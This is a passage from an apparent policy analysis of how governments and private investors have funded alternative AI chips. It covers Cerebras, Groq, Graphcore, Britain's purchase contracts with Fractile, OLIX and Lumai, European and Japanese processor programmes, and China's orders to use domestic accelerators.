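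Money from Abu Dhabi was much more important. G42 accounted for 85% of Cerebras's revenue in 2024. In 2025 it accounted for 24%, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence for another 62%. Together they paid about $685 million over the two years, compared with total revenue of $24.6 million in 2022. The university is a public institution. G42 is a company, but an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund has invested in it, and its chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Cerebras is therefore a poor example of diversification without the state, but it may show how a large public or semi-public order can sustain an unusual architecture until private customers want it.

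Cerebras now has those customers. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reports adjusted revenue of $230.9 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, and $26 billion of unfilled orders. Much of that total comes from OpenAI, and Cerebras was still losing money on its operations. OpenAI also has the kind of influence that weapons laboratories once sought. The two companies have agreed to design future models and chips together, and their contract stops Cerebras from selling certain products to some of OpenAI's competitors.

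Amazon plans to use the Cerebras wafer alongside its own Trainium chips. Trainium will process the user's prompt, a step limited by arithmetic speed, and the Cerebras system will generate the answer, a step limited by memory speed. An alternative accelerator can therefore be used for part of a job without replacing the chip that does the rest.

### Groq and its deal with Nvidia

Jonathan Ross, who had worked on the first TPU, helped found Groq in 2016. Its inference chip has about 230 megabytes of fast memory and no external memory. A GPU's hardware schedules work as it runs, but Groq's compiler schedules everything in advance, down to the clock cycle in which each number moves, so a calculation takes the same time on every run.

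This speed requires many chips. A model with 70 billion parameters needs at least 300 Groq chips at one byte per parameter, although it would fit in the memory of a single H200. Such a system makes sense only if many users share it. Groq found it hard to sell hardware and turned to a cloud service, which let customers use the chips without learning to program them. Its largest announced customer was again a Gulf state. In February 2025 Groq said that Saudi Arabia had committed $1.5 billion.

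On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that Nvidia would license its inference technology. Ross moved to Nvidia, along with Groq's president and other staff. Groq remained independent under a new chief executive and kept its cloud service. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq may offer the technology to others, but it has lost many of the people who understood it best. The companies did not publish a price, but press reports put it at $20 billion, about three times Groq's valuation three months earlier. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* calls the deal a defensive acquisition. This misdescribes the terms but is a reasonable reading of the effect.

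The deal could help or hurt diversification. Nvidia may bring Groq's ideas to far more customers than Groq could reach, but customers who wanted an alternative to Nvidia now have one fewer. A government that funds a start-up's chip could lose its independent supplier to a similar deal just when the design proves valuable.

### Why Graphcore failed to win customers

Graphcore, founded in Bristol in 2016, raised about $700 million, and investors valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020. Its second chip had 1,472 cores, and each had its own memory and could run its own program. The cores calculated, waited for the slowest to finish, exchanged data, and started again. The design suited irregular neural networks with many branches or missing connections, which Graphcore expected to become important.

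AI companies instead built ever larger language models. These models mostly do regular matrix multiplication, which GPUs already did well. Graphcore's chip held only about 0.9 billion bytes of fast memory, so a model with 175 billion parameters would fill almost 400 chips at two bytes per parameter. The chip's external memory was much slower than a GPU's. Programmers also had to adapt their models to Graphcore's own software, Poplar, and the chip often had only a small advantage on the models they wanted to run.

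Microsoft offered Graphcore's chips in its cloud from 2019 but never became the large customer that Graphcore needed. In 2022 Graphcore had revenue of $2.7 million and lost about $205 million. American export controls then led it to leave China. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, bought Graphcore in July 2024 for a reported $600 million, less than investors had put in.

### The five compared

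None of the five has published the design cost of a single chip, so the table gives the nearest available figure.

| Accelerator | Spending | First large customer | Software | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Not published | Google | TensorFlow programs that also ran on GPUs | Mass production and growing outside sales |
| Trainium | Not published | Amazon, then Anthropic | Amazon's compiler for standard AI libraries | Mass production, mainly for Amazon's cloud |
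| Cerebras | $402 million on research and development in 2024 and 2025 | G42 | Compiler for standard AI programs, or a cloud service | Stock-market listing and large orders, but no operating profit |
| Groq | Not published | Saudi Arabia | Compiler that schedules every step, or a cloud service | Licence to Nvidia, which hired its leaders |
| Graphcore | About $700 million raised | None | Poplar | Sale to SoftBank |

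Cerebras and Graphcore are the most useful companies to compare. They started in the same year, and by the end of 2021 each had raised roughly $700 million. Both relied on fast memory inside the chip, and both had very little revenue in 2022. Argonne installed machines from both, as well as from Groq, so a laboratory's purchase cannot explain why their fortunes differed. One possible explanation is the large order Cerebras received from Abu Dhabi. Another is that a Cerebras wafer holds about 50 times as much memory as a Graphcore chip, which made it better suited to language models as they grew. Two companies are too few to tell how much each factor mattered.

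Private investors have paid for alternatives to the GPU that run today's models faster or more cheaply. A public programme with the same aim therefore deserves little credit unless there is evidence that investors had declined to fund its design. All four surviving designs are digital chips that run much the same models as a GPU, so this reasoning applies less to public support for analogue, optical or neuromorphic chips.

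The sample also leaves out most of the failures. Wave Computing, which made dataflow chips for AI, filed for bankruptcy in 2020. Intel bought the start-up Nervana in 2016 and dropped its chips less than four years later. Mythic, which makes analogue in-memory chips, ran out of money in 2022 before new investors rescued it. A full list would make private funding look less reliable, just as the Army's and Navy's abandoned circuit programmes make public funding look less reliable.

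The successful companies also benefited from public funding. Jouppi and colleagues cite H. T. Kung's 1980 work on systolic arrays, which federal research money helped pay for. The TPU team also included Norman Jouppi and David Patterson, who had worked on the DARPA-funded RISC processors at Stanford and Berkeley. Google might have found other engineers and another design, but a comparison that counts the TPU as purely private leaves out the contribution of public research to the ones it used.

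## Public programmes for alternative chips in Britain, Europe and Japan

Investors and cloud companies already pay for many unusual AI chips, so public money adds something only if it supports work they would have neglected or done later. Britain is trying to do this by agreeing to buy chips before they are finished. The European Union has mostly funded research and development. Japan commissioned a custom processor for its largest supercomputer, then turned to Nvidia for the next one.

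### Britain's promise to buy

In November 2025 the British government offered to be the "first customer" for new AI chips. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, the AI minister promised up to £100 million to buy chips from British companies for public supercomputers once the chips reached a performance benchmark (Narayan, 2025). According to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* (Smyth and Heikkilä, 2025), the government modelled the promise on its purchases of COVID vaccines, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, acknowledged that the sum sounded small.

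The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, raised the amount to £150 million and scheduled the awards for that summer. The awards came on 6 December. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) notes that the announcement did not give each company's share of the money or delivery date.

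For some months it was unclear whether foreign companies could win. RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) found the wording of the June announcement ambiguous, and Raconteur noted that the plan did not require the chips to be British.

### Three designs for inference

All three companies make hardware for inference, which consists of prefill, when the model processes the prompt, and decode, when it writes the answer.

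Fractile's design stacks memory and arithmetic units on top of each other. A GPU normally uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the type of memory in most computers. The HBM sits beside the processor, and data pass through connections along the processor's edge. If the memory sits directly on the processor, connections can cover the whole surface. For example, a chip measuring 25 millimetres on each side, with connections 0.05 millimetres apart, has room for 500 connections in a single row along one edge and 250,000 across its surface.

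Evertiq's *UK chip startup Fractile raises $720 million in Series C* (2026) describes Fractile's stacked DRAM as much faster than HBM, with enough capacity for the largest models. Fractile still has to show that it can make these stacks reliably and cheaply. Heat from the processor makes DRAM lose its stored charge faster, and a fault in one layer can ruin the others. The company had not shipped a product by November 2026, according to *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C* (2026), and plans to launch its first chip in 2027.

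OLIX is developing a decode chip, the DX-1. SiliconANGLE's *Netflix co-founder backs $312M round for optical inference appliance maker Olix* (2026) reports that the chip keeps the model in SRAM, a fast type of on-chip memory, and uses no HBM. Groq and Cerebras made the same choice. SRAM takes up far more space per bit than DRAM, so a large model needs many chips. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 billion bytes. If each chip held a billion bytes, the weights alone would fill 500 chips. The stored data for users' conversations can take up even more room than the weights.

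The chips therefore need good connections. OLIX plans to link them with light, using many slow channels instead of a few fast ones. The calculations remain electronic. OLIX has not yet shown that customers can keep hundreds of these chips busy at a reasonable cost.

Lumai, a spin-out from the University of Oxford, does part of the calculation with light. Its Iris servers represent numbers as the brightness of light beams. Suppose two beams with brightnesses of 3 and 4 pass through filters that transmit 20% and 50% of the light. They come out at 0.6 and 2. A lens directs both onto one detector, which reads 2.6, the sum of the two products. A larger system does this for many rows and columns at once. Brightness cannot be negative, so negative weights need an extra step. Noise in the detectors also limits precision.

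Lumai's servers are meant for prefill, with ordinary chips handling decode. Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*, a company press release, claims that this combination is at least 16 times as energy-efficient per inference as silicon alone. That can't be true of every workload. Unless the decode chips also improve, a system in which prefill accounts for half the energy could at most double its efficiency, even if optical prefill used no energy. A sixteenfold gain would require prefill to account for at least 94% of the original energy. Prefill might account for that much when a model reads a long document and gives a one-line answer, but not when it writes out thousands of tokens of reasoning.

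### Is it an advance market commitment?

The government calls the programme an advance market commitment. In *A decisive shift to power British AI*, it defines the term much as economists do. The hardware must outperform "current state-of-the-art hardware", but the document does not specify a test or a margin.

Those details could decide which chips pass. A chip might answer one user faster than a GPU but cost more per token when hundreds of users share it. The date of the comparison matters too. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from the science and technology department then in charge, gave early 2028 as the expected date for the chips to be running. The memory speed of Nvidia's main data-centre GPU nearly tripled between the 2024 and 2026 generations, so a company that had promised twice the speed of the 2024 chip would already be behind.

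The pneumococcal vaccine fund is a useful comparison because economists helped to design it as an advance market commitment.

| Feature | Vaccine fund | British chip contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of development | Two vaccines were nearly ready, and a third came later | Fractile and OLIX had no product on sale, while Lumai had launched one in April 2026 |
| Requirements | A published description of the vaccine needed | Better performance than existing hardware, with no figure in the announcements |
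| Eligible suppliers | Any company whose vaccine qualified, while money remained | Three chosen companies |
| Who decides to buy | Low-income countries, which had to want the vaccine | The government that made the promise |
| Payment | For doses supplied | After a benchmark, according to the 2025 letter, with no schedule in the December announcement |

The British contracts are better described as conditional advance purchases. They commit almost the whole budget to three suppliers, and the buyer has already decided to buy. The donors to the vaccine fund also signed supply agreements with named companies, GSK and Pfizer, but the fund kept money for later competitors and paid only if somebody other than the donors wanted the product. The British contracts are closer to the COVID vaccine purchases that inspired them, in which governments signed with particular companies before trials had finished.

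Whatever the contracts are called, they work more like development grants if the companies receive large payments before their hardware passes a demanding test.

### The orders and private investment

The companies have very different amounts of private money.

| Company | Recent funding rounds | Latest reported valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Fractile | $220 million (£165 million) in May 2026 and $720 million in November 2026 | $7 billion |
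| OLIX | $220 million in February 2026 and $312 million in August 2026 | $3.3 billion |
| Lumai | Just over $10 million in 2025 | Not published |

At the exchange rate implied by Fractile's May round, the three contracts are worth about $196 million. An equal split would give each company about $65 million, which is 7% of what Fractile raised in 2026 and 12% of what OLIX raised, but more than six times Lumai's 2025 round. The money is revenue, so the companies have to pay for manufacturing out of it. In the earlier example, where a chip costs £300 million to design and earns a margin of half its price, a third of the British order would cover about 8% of the design cost.

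Fractile also had a private customer first. Dina (2026), in *Fractile in talks to raise at a $6.5bn valuation*, cites a Bloomberg report from August that the company had agreed to supply the AI company Anthropic. The government had announced its promise nine months earlier, so investors may have considered it. But £100 million to be shared among several companies is a poor explanation for a valuation that rose about sevenfold between May and November, and a large AI company's order is a better one. Fractile would very probably have brought its chip to market without the British contract.

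The state is also a shareholder. Its Sovereign AI fund invested in OLIX in the summer (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, 2026) and joined Fractile's November round with the state-owned British Business Bank (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). The public will share in the profits if these companies do well, but other buyers will learn less from a shareholder's order than from one by a customer with no stake in the company.

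The contract could matter much more for Lumai. The company had little capital for a chip designer, and an optical system needs expensive engineering before large customers will trust it. If Lumai receives a substantial share of the money and later sells to private data centres, it will be reasonable to credit the British programme with helping an unusual architecture reach the market.

### A supercomputer with several kinds of chip

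The hardware will go into a new supercomputer for the AI Research Resource, which gives British researchers, small companies and public bodies free computing time. In its notice, DSIT divides the planned £750 million among three uses.

| Use | Budget | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| New inference hardware from the purchase commitment | £150 million | Early 2028 |
| Further specialised chips | £250 million | The financial year 2029–30 |
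| Established companies' hardware, the data centre and related infrastructure | £350 million | No separate date |

The first phase needs up to 10 megawatts. Even if the new chips use all of that power, the British purchase will be small by commercial standards, since OpenAI's order from Cerebras was for 750 megawatts. In late July 2026 DSIT was still looking for an organisation to host the machine, so the chips could be ready before the building is.

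A mixed machine could run prefill on Lumai's servers and decode on chips from OLIX or Fractile, but it would have to move a lot of data between them. During prefill, a typical model with 70 billion parameters stores about 330,000 bytes for each token, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens produces about 33 billion bytes. A link that carried 100 billion bytes a second would take about a third of a second to move them, which would cancel some of the benefit of faster chips. Researchers could learn a lot from trying this, because a company that sells only one part has less opportunity to test the whole system.

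The second purchase, worth £250 million, may prove more useful than the first because officials can see how the first chips perform before choosing what to buy. They could also pick a company that missed the first round. But if the first phase is late, they may have to place the second order without those results.

### ARIA's research and the Scaling Inference Lab

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research, has supported a more ambitious change in architecture. In its *Scaling Compute TA4 RFP* (2024), ARIA aimed to cut the hardware cost of training large AI models more than a thousandfold, without relying mainly on the most advanced chip factories. It planned to measure progress with three training tasks from MLPerf, a widely used set of AI performance tests.

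The Next Web's *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* puts ARIA's commitment to the programme at £100 million, half of it for the Scaling Inference Lab. The lab tests new hardware on realistic AI workloads in a commercial data centre. British public funding has therefore shifted partly from cheaper training towards inference, where start-ups are closer to having products. The hardware plan added at least £20 million for the lab, although EconoTimes' *Britain Says AI Hardware Support Topped £300 Million Since June* (2026) reported that the government and ARIA described the total differently.

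In November 2026 ARIA announced that Lumai's servers would be the lab's first optical system. This should test Lumai's energy claims much better than a demonstration in the company's own laboratory would. A fair test would count the electricity used for lasers, detectors, conversion between light and electrical signals, and cooling. It would also compare the accuracy of the answers, since a noisy analogue system can save energy by calculating less precisely.

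The lab is also testing optical links between chips. Oriole Networks, a University College London spin-out, is working there with AMD to connect AMD's accelerators with light. If the system succeeds, it could help British technology spread by making GPUs more useful, which might be easier than persuading customers to replace them.

The results will be most useful to other buyers if the lab publishes failures as well as successes. Start-ups may resist, since one bad test could deter investors. The lab and the company could agree before each trial which measurements will be published, so that the company cannot withdraw only the unfavourable ones.

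### Keeping companies, saving energy and changing architecture

British ministers have given several reasons for the programme, and a chip could satisfy one without satisfying the others. The most prominent is to keep companies in the country. SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024, and the American company Qualcomm later bought Alphawave, another British chip designer. Kendall wants Britain to win 5% of the world market for AI chips. A company could contribute to that share with a fairly conventional design.

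A government purchase order gives a company a reason to stay in Britain but does not stop its owners from selling it. Fractile's main investors include large American funds, and a buyer could easily outbid the British state. A shareholding would give the government more control only if it came with a right to block a sale or a move abroad.

Saving energy is a separate aim, and a foreign chip that used less electricity for the same work would serve it as well as a British one. Lower energy costs could lead companies to run more AI, so a more efficient chip would not necessarily reduce total consumption.

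A change of architecture might succeed even after the original company has failed or left. If Fractile's stacked memory works, Nvidia could adopt something similar. The programme would then have influenced the industry, though British taxpayers might get little of the profit. Limiting support to British companies makes such influence less likely because it excludes good foreign designs. But the competition did not specify an architecture, and the Air Force evidence suggests that this kind of freedom helps.

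In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kendall (2025) included company valuations and stock-market listings among the department's measures of success. Fractile had succeeded by the valuation measure before it sold a chip. The December announcement's figure of 450 jobs is also a weak measure, because a company with $940 million of new funding would have hired many people anyway.

### European processors and foreign accelerators

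The European Union has been developing its own chips for longer than Britain, but it still buys American accelerators for its largest computers. In August 2026 EuroHPC, the public body that buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries, ordered a machine called LUMI-AI for Finland. Bull, a computer company owned by the French state, will build it under a contract worth €387.8 million (Helenius, 2026, *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, reports that AMD will supply the chips and that the network and cooling system will be European.

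That contract is worth about as much as the combined budgets of Europe's two main processor programmes. The European Processor Initiative began in 2018 and had about €150 million for its first two phases. It supported Rhea, a general-purpose processor from the French company SiPearl, and an experimental accelerator called EPAC. EPAC uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company can build on without paying a licence fee.

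The initiative produced working EPAC test chips in 2021, but their users have mainly been researchers. SiPearl had hoped to release its Rhea chip in the early 2020s but sent the final design to the manufacturer only in 2025. Rhea is meant for one section of JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer. The other section, which does most of the calculation, has about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators and was already running in 2025. Because JUPITER did not depend on Rhea, scientists could start using it before the chip was ready, but SiPearl missed the chance to prove itself when the machine opened.

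Digital Autonomy with RISC-V in Europe (DARE) started in March 2025 with a budget of €240 million for its first three years. It has 38 partners and plans to develop three chips.

| Chip | Main designer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerator | Axelera AI, Netherlands | Inference, with much of the arithmetic done inside the memory |
| Vector accelerator | Openchip, Spain | Scientific calculation and some AI |
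| General-purpose processor | Codasip, Germany | Running the operating system and ordinary programs |

Axelera's part is the closest to Britain's programme. The company uses a digital form of in-memory computing, which avoids the noise of the analogue kind. EuroHPC awarded it up to €61.6 million to develop a larger chip than those it already sells for cameras, robots and other equipment outside data centres. Axelera therefore brings existing customers and software to the project, which a university prototype would lack.

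Codasip's experience shows the risk of relying on small suppliers. It put itself up for sale in July 2025, four months after DARE began. A new owner may continue the work, but the change can still disrupt a project that needs three chips and their software to be ready together.

DARE is too recent to judge by sales, but the processor initiative can be judged provisionally. In eight years it has trained engineers and produced designs, but not an accelerator that AI companies want to buy. Its budget was also small. It had €150 million over those eight years, or less than €20 million a year, spread over two kinds of chip and many organisations.

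### SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS

Two European neuromorphic machines differ much more from GPUs. Both received money from the Human Brain Project, an EU research programme that ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €607 million. Most of that went to neuroscience, medicine and software, so the machines themselves cost far less.

SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, reached its full size of one million processor cores in 2018 after about £15 million of funding. Each core is a small Arm processor that simulates a group of neurons in software and sends a short message whenever one of them produces a pulse. A neuron may send its pulse to thousands of others, so the network between the chips can copy a message along the way instead of requiring the core to send it thousands of times.

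BrainScaleS, at Heidelberg University, uses analogue circuits that behave like neurons. The voltage in a circuit rises as pulses arrive, and the circuit produces its own pulse when the voltage crosses a threshold. The first version put about 200,000 of these circuits on each silicon wafer and ran about 10,000 times as fast as a biological brain. At that speed, a day of biological time takes less than nine seconds, which is useful for studying slow learning. But researchers have to calibrate the circuits because there are small differences between them.

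Scientists could use both machines over the internet, which is more than many experimental chip projects achieve. The machines served their main purpose, brain research, but have had little effect on commercial AI. Companies were training ever larger conventional networks during the same years, and neither machine was designed for the large matrix multiplications those networks need.

SpiNNaker's commercial successor, SpiNNaker2, adds circuits for conventional neural networks. Researchers in Dresden and Manchester designed it, and the German company SpiNNcloud sells it. SpiNNcloud's customers include Sandia and Leipzig University, both public institutions. European funding has brought a neuromorphic chip to market, but private companies have yet to adopt it.

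### Japan's Fugaku and its successor

Japan made a much larger commitment to a single processor. The public research institute RIKEN and the electronics company Fujitsu developed the A64FX chip for Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about ¥130 billion, including about ¥110 billion of public money. They used nine kinds of scientific program, from drug discovery to weather forecasting, to guide the design.

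The A64FX is a general-purpose processor with some features of an accelerator. It has 48 main cores with HBM beside them, so it can read about a trillion bytes a second from memory. Programmers don't have to divide their work between a processor and a separate GPU. Fugaku, which has 158,976 of these chips, was the fastest computer on the TOP500 list from June 2020 until Frontier overtook it in 2022. It also led a test in which memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed.

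Fugaku succeeded as a scientific computer. Researchers used it for many purposes, including simulating how droplets spread during the COVID pandemic. It did better than ILLIAC IV or the STAR-100, partly because its designers worked with a wide range of real programs from the beginning.

The A64FX processor did less well outside Japan. Fujitsu sold smaller machines that used it, and the American company HPE offered it too, but most buyers were universities and public laboratories. Fujitsu also worked with Arm on instructions that let the same program run on processors with different vector lengths. The A64FX was the first chip to use them, and Amazon and Nvidia later included them in their general-purpose processors. Arm might have developed these instructions anyway, but the Fugaku project gave it an early partner with a demanding use for them.

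Fugaku was weaker at AI. It can perform about 2.15 billion billion 16-bit operations a second, roughly as many as 2,150 H100s. At the H100's release price, that many GPUs would cost about $73 million, compared with about $1.2 billion for Fugaku. The comparison somewhat favours the GPUs, since the H100 arrived two years later and the $73 million excludes the rest of the computer. Still, the difference is large enough to show why a laboratory that wanted to train AI models would choose GPUs.

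In 2024, a Japanese team released a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on almost 14,000 of Fugaku's processors. The researchers first had to adapt standard AI software and rewrite the matrix-multiplication routines, which made training about six times as fast. Nvidia supplied equivalent routines to users of its GPUs.

In August 2025 RIKEN announced that Nvidia would join Fujitsu in designing Fugaku's successor, which should start running around 2030. Fujitsu will again supply the general-purpose processor, and Nvidia will supply GPUs, which no previous flagship Japanese supercomputer had used. The partners plan to design the connection between the two chips together. RIKEN wants the new machine to combine simulation with AI.

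Japan kept the part of the design where Fujitsu had succeeded before and bought the accelerator from the market leader. This is strong evidence that a custom processor can meet a government's scientific needs without becoming the basis for its AI work.

### Observations that would count as success

The British contracts are too recent to judge by results. The following observations would be better evidence than funding rounds or announcements.

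| Aim | Evidence of success |
|---|---|
| Bring a new design to market | A chip that investors had declined to fund passes an independent test and goes on sale |
| Win private adoption | Companies without public support buy the chip at full price, then order more |
| Save energy | The whole system uses less electricity per token than the best GPU of the same year, with equal accuracy and response time |
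| Keep companies in Britain | The companies still design their main products there several years after the public orders end |
| Change the industry's architecture | Other chip companies adopt the approach, or independent programmers begin to write software for it |

Some of this evidence could arrive soon. Fractile plans to supply customers in the second half of 2027, and its private sales may reveal more about demand than the supercomputer does. Lumai's trial would show whether optical prefill saves energy outside the company's own tests. By 2029 officials should also know which of the three designs researchers choose when they have free access to all of them and to GPUs. If officials then spend the £250 million only on the designs that performed best, the first purchase will have been useful even if one or two of the companies fail.

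## China's orders to use domestic AI chips

Chinese authorities have told some buyers which AI chips they may install, whereas Britain's chip contracts and Japan's Fugaku left private companies free to choose their own. The Chinese market took about 2 million accelerators in the first half of 2026. China's orders are the largest current government attempt to redirect demand for AI chips, but US export controls have also pushed many of the same buyers toward domestic chips.

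### What the authorities have ordered

The best-known order became public in November 2025. According to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, new data centres that have received any state money must use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The sources did not name the body that issued the order, and it was unclear whether the order covered the whole country. It could affect many projects, since most Chinese data centres have had some state funding. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the order as in force, but the entry was last updated on the day of the Reuters report.

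The government also controls imports. President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 to China in December 2025, but Chinese officials were slow to let the chips in, partly to protect domestic chipmakers. According to The Straits Times (*China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026), officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July 2026 that they could buy some if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be less than 200,000. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as temporary relief for companies short of training chips.

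China was still drafting a much larger plan in June 2026. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a five-year, $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres with 80% domestic technology. PCWPlus' *Kína brutális pénzt öntene az AI-adatközpontokba, de a chipek keresztbe tehetnek* adds that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, is writing the plan and that state telecom companies could run most of the sites. If half the money bought accelerators and 80% of those were Chinese, domestic suppliers would receive about $118 billion, roughly 600 times the value of the British contracts. But the whole plan averages $59 billion a year, 8% of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

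### Shipments and compliance

The latest sales estimates come from the market research company IDC. The table combines figures from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) and Southern Metropolis Daily's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026).

| Supplier | Accelerators shipped in China, January to June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
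| T-Head (owned by Alibaba) | 133,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 50,000 to 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (owned by Baidu) | 50,000 to 100,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | 50,000 to 100,000 | 3% |

Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped up to 270,000 more. Nvidia's remaining share is hard to reconcile with the company's statements in November 2025 that its share of the Chinese market was zero, and in May 2026 that it had earned nothing from the H200 there. IDC's count may include older stock, weaker models and chips that arrived through other companies. Xu Zhijun, a rotating chairman of Huawei, said in September that Nvidia's share was difficult to measure but that Huawei had probably overtaken it.

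None of these figures separates state-funded data centres from private ones, so they cannot show how many buyers obeyed the November order. The direct evidence comes from a handful of projects. Reuters reported that a private company had suspended a state-funded data centre in the north-west that was meant to use Nvidia chips. According to *China's Z.ai reportedly powers up 1GW data center* (Hsiao, 2026), the Chinese AI developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that runs only on Chinese chips.

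Some buyers who want to comply may not find enough chips. 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) reports that shortages of advanced memory and other parts limit the 2026 output of Huawei's new 950DT to hundreds of thousands of chips. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to meet 45% of domestic demand for AI chips in 2026 and 68% in 2027, but reaching those shares depends on better manufacturing and a domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory.

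### How Huawei's Ascend chips work

Huawei's Ascend accelerators do most of their arithmetic in cube units, which multiply matrices, and vector units, which apply simpler operations to lists of numbers. In the original design, a cube unit could multiply two 16-by-16 matrices, which takes 4,096 multiplications, in one clock cycle.

To run one layer of a neural network, the chip uses a transfer engine to copy a block of weights and a block of inputs from main memory into small buffers beside the cube unit. The cube unit multiplies the two blocks, and the vector unit then applies the remaining steps, such as replacing negative results with zero. Another transfer copies the results back to main memory. A fast program copies the next blocks while the cube unit is multiplying the current ones.

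In early Ascend chips, one control unit directed both the cube unit and the vector unit, and the cube unit passed results directly to the vector unit through a shared buffer, as *NeutronSparse* (2026) explains. Huawei later put the cube and vector units in separate cores. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes this design in the Ascend 910C, which joins two pieces of silicon in one package. The cores can work independently, but they must exchange results through memory farther away.

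| | Nvidia GPU | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix and other arithmetic | Together in each of many similar processors | In separate cube and vector cores |
| While data are on their way | Hardware switches to other streams of instructions | The program must have requested the data early enough |
| Fast memory near the arithmetic | Partly managed by hardware | Mostly managed by the program |

The Ascend design uses less of the chip for scheduling and leaves more work to programmers and compilers. An adapter lets programs written in PyTorch, the most popular AI library, use Huawei's software stack, CANN. A model built from standard operations may need few changes, but an unusual operation can require new code written for Ascend.

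Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip division, told the Chinese press that software had been a huge obstacle two years earlier. He believes new compiler languages have since reduced the advantage of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and that leading AI laboratories care less about it. Huawei has an interest in that claim, and in late 2025 Reuters found developers still reluctant to leave Nvidia's software.

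### A new architecture or a new supplier?

China has moved away from the GPU, measured by the number of chips. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that IDC counted 991,000 GPUs in the first half of 2026, down 26% in a year, and 1,016,000 accelerators of other types, up almost 80%. No programme in Britain, Europe or Japan has come close to this level of adoption. However, the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power, because a top Nvidia chip is as powerful as several Huawei Ascend chips.

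These designs predate the purchasing orders. Huawei presented the Ascend architecture in 2018, seven years before the order on state-funded data centres. Cambricon's older design grew out of a research project at the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The project team published a neural-network accelerator called DianNao in 2014. Its leaders founded Cambricon in 2016, and Huawei used the company's technology in a phone chip before developing its own. If public money helped bring a Chinese alternative to market, it did so mainly through early research.

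The orders also specify a chip's origin but not its architecture. Hygon and Moore Threads sell GPUs, so a state-funded data centre can comply without adopting a new kind of chip.

Huawei and Nvidia are borrowing from each other's designs. Huawei's Ascend 950 series adds a GPU-style way of programming the vector cores, in which many threads run the same instructions on different data, and it can fetch memory in smaller pieces. This makes irregular programs easier to write. Since 2022, Nvidia has included a unit that copies whole blocks of data in the background, much like Ascend's transfer engines. The orders have therefore mostly changed who supplies the chips. The domestic chips differ from GPUs in architecture, though perhaps less with each generation, and they run largely the same models.

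### Large clusters of weaker chips

The way Huawei connects its chips is a stronger candidate for a new design. The CloudMatrix384 contains 384 Ascend 910Cs in 48 servers. In most data centres, accelerators exchange data quickly within a server or rack but much more slowly beyond it. Huawei's network, Unified Bus, gives chips a fast direct path to one another across all 48 servers, so a large model can spread over many more chips, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

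For DeepSeek's V3 model, a 910C would take about 0.026 milliseconds to transfer the data for one token over Unified Bus, compared with 0.2 milliseconds over the ordinary network between servers. V3 is a mixture of experts, meaning each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. In each of 58 layers, a token goes to eight experts that may sit on different chips. Each expert receives 7,168 numbers at one byte each and returns 7,168 at two bytes each, so one token generates about 10 million bytes of traffic. A 910C can send roughly 390 billion bytes a second over Unified Bus and 50 billion over the ordinary network.

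SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, compared the system in 2025 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs.

| | CloudMatrix384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second | 300,000 trillion | 180,000 trillion |
| Per accelerator | 780 trillion | 2,500 trillion |
| Memory | 49 trillion bytes | 14 trillion bytes |
| Power | About 560 kilowatts | About 145 kilowatts |

Huawei's system was faster overall despite its much weaker chips, but it used about 2.3 times as much energy per operation. This trade-off is easier to accept in China, which has plenty of electricity but is short of advanced chips.

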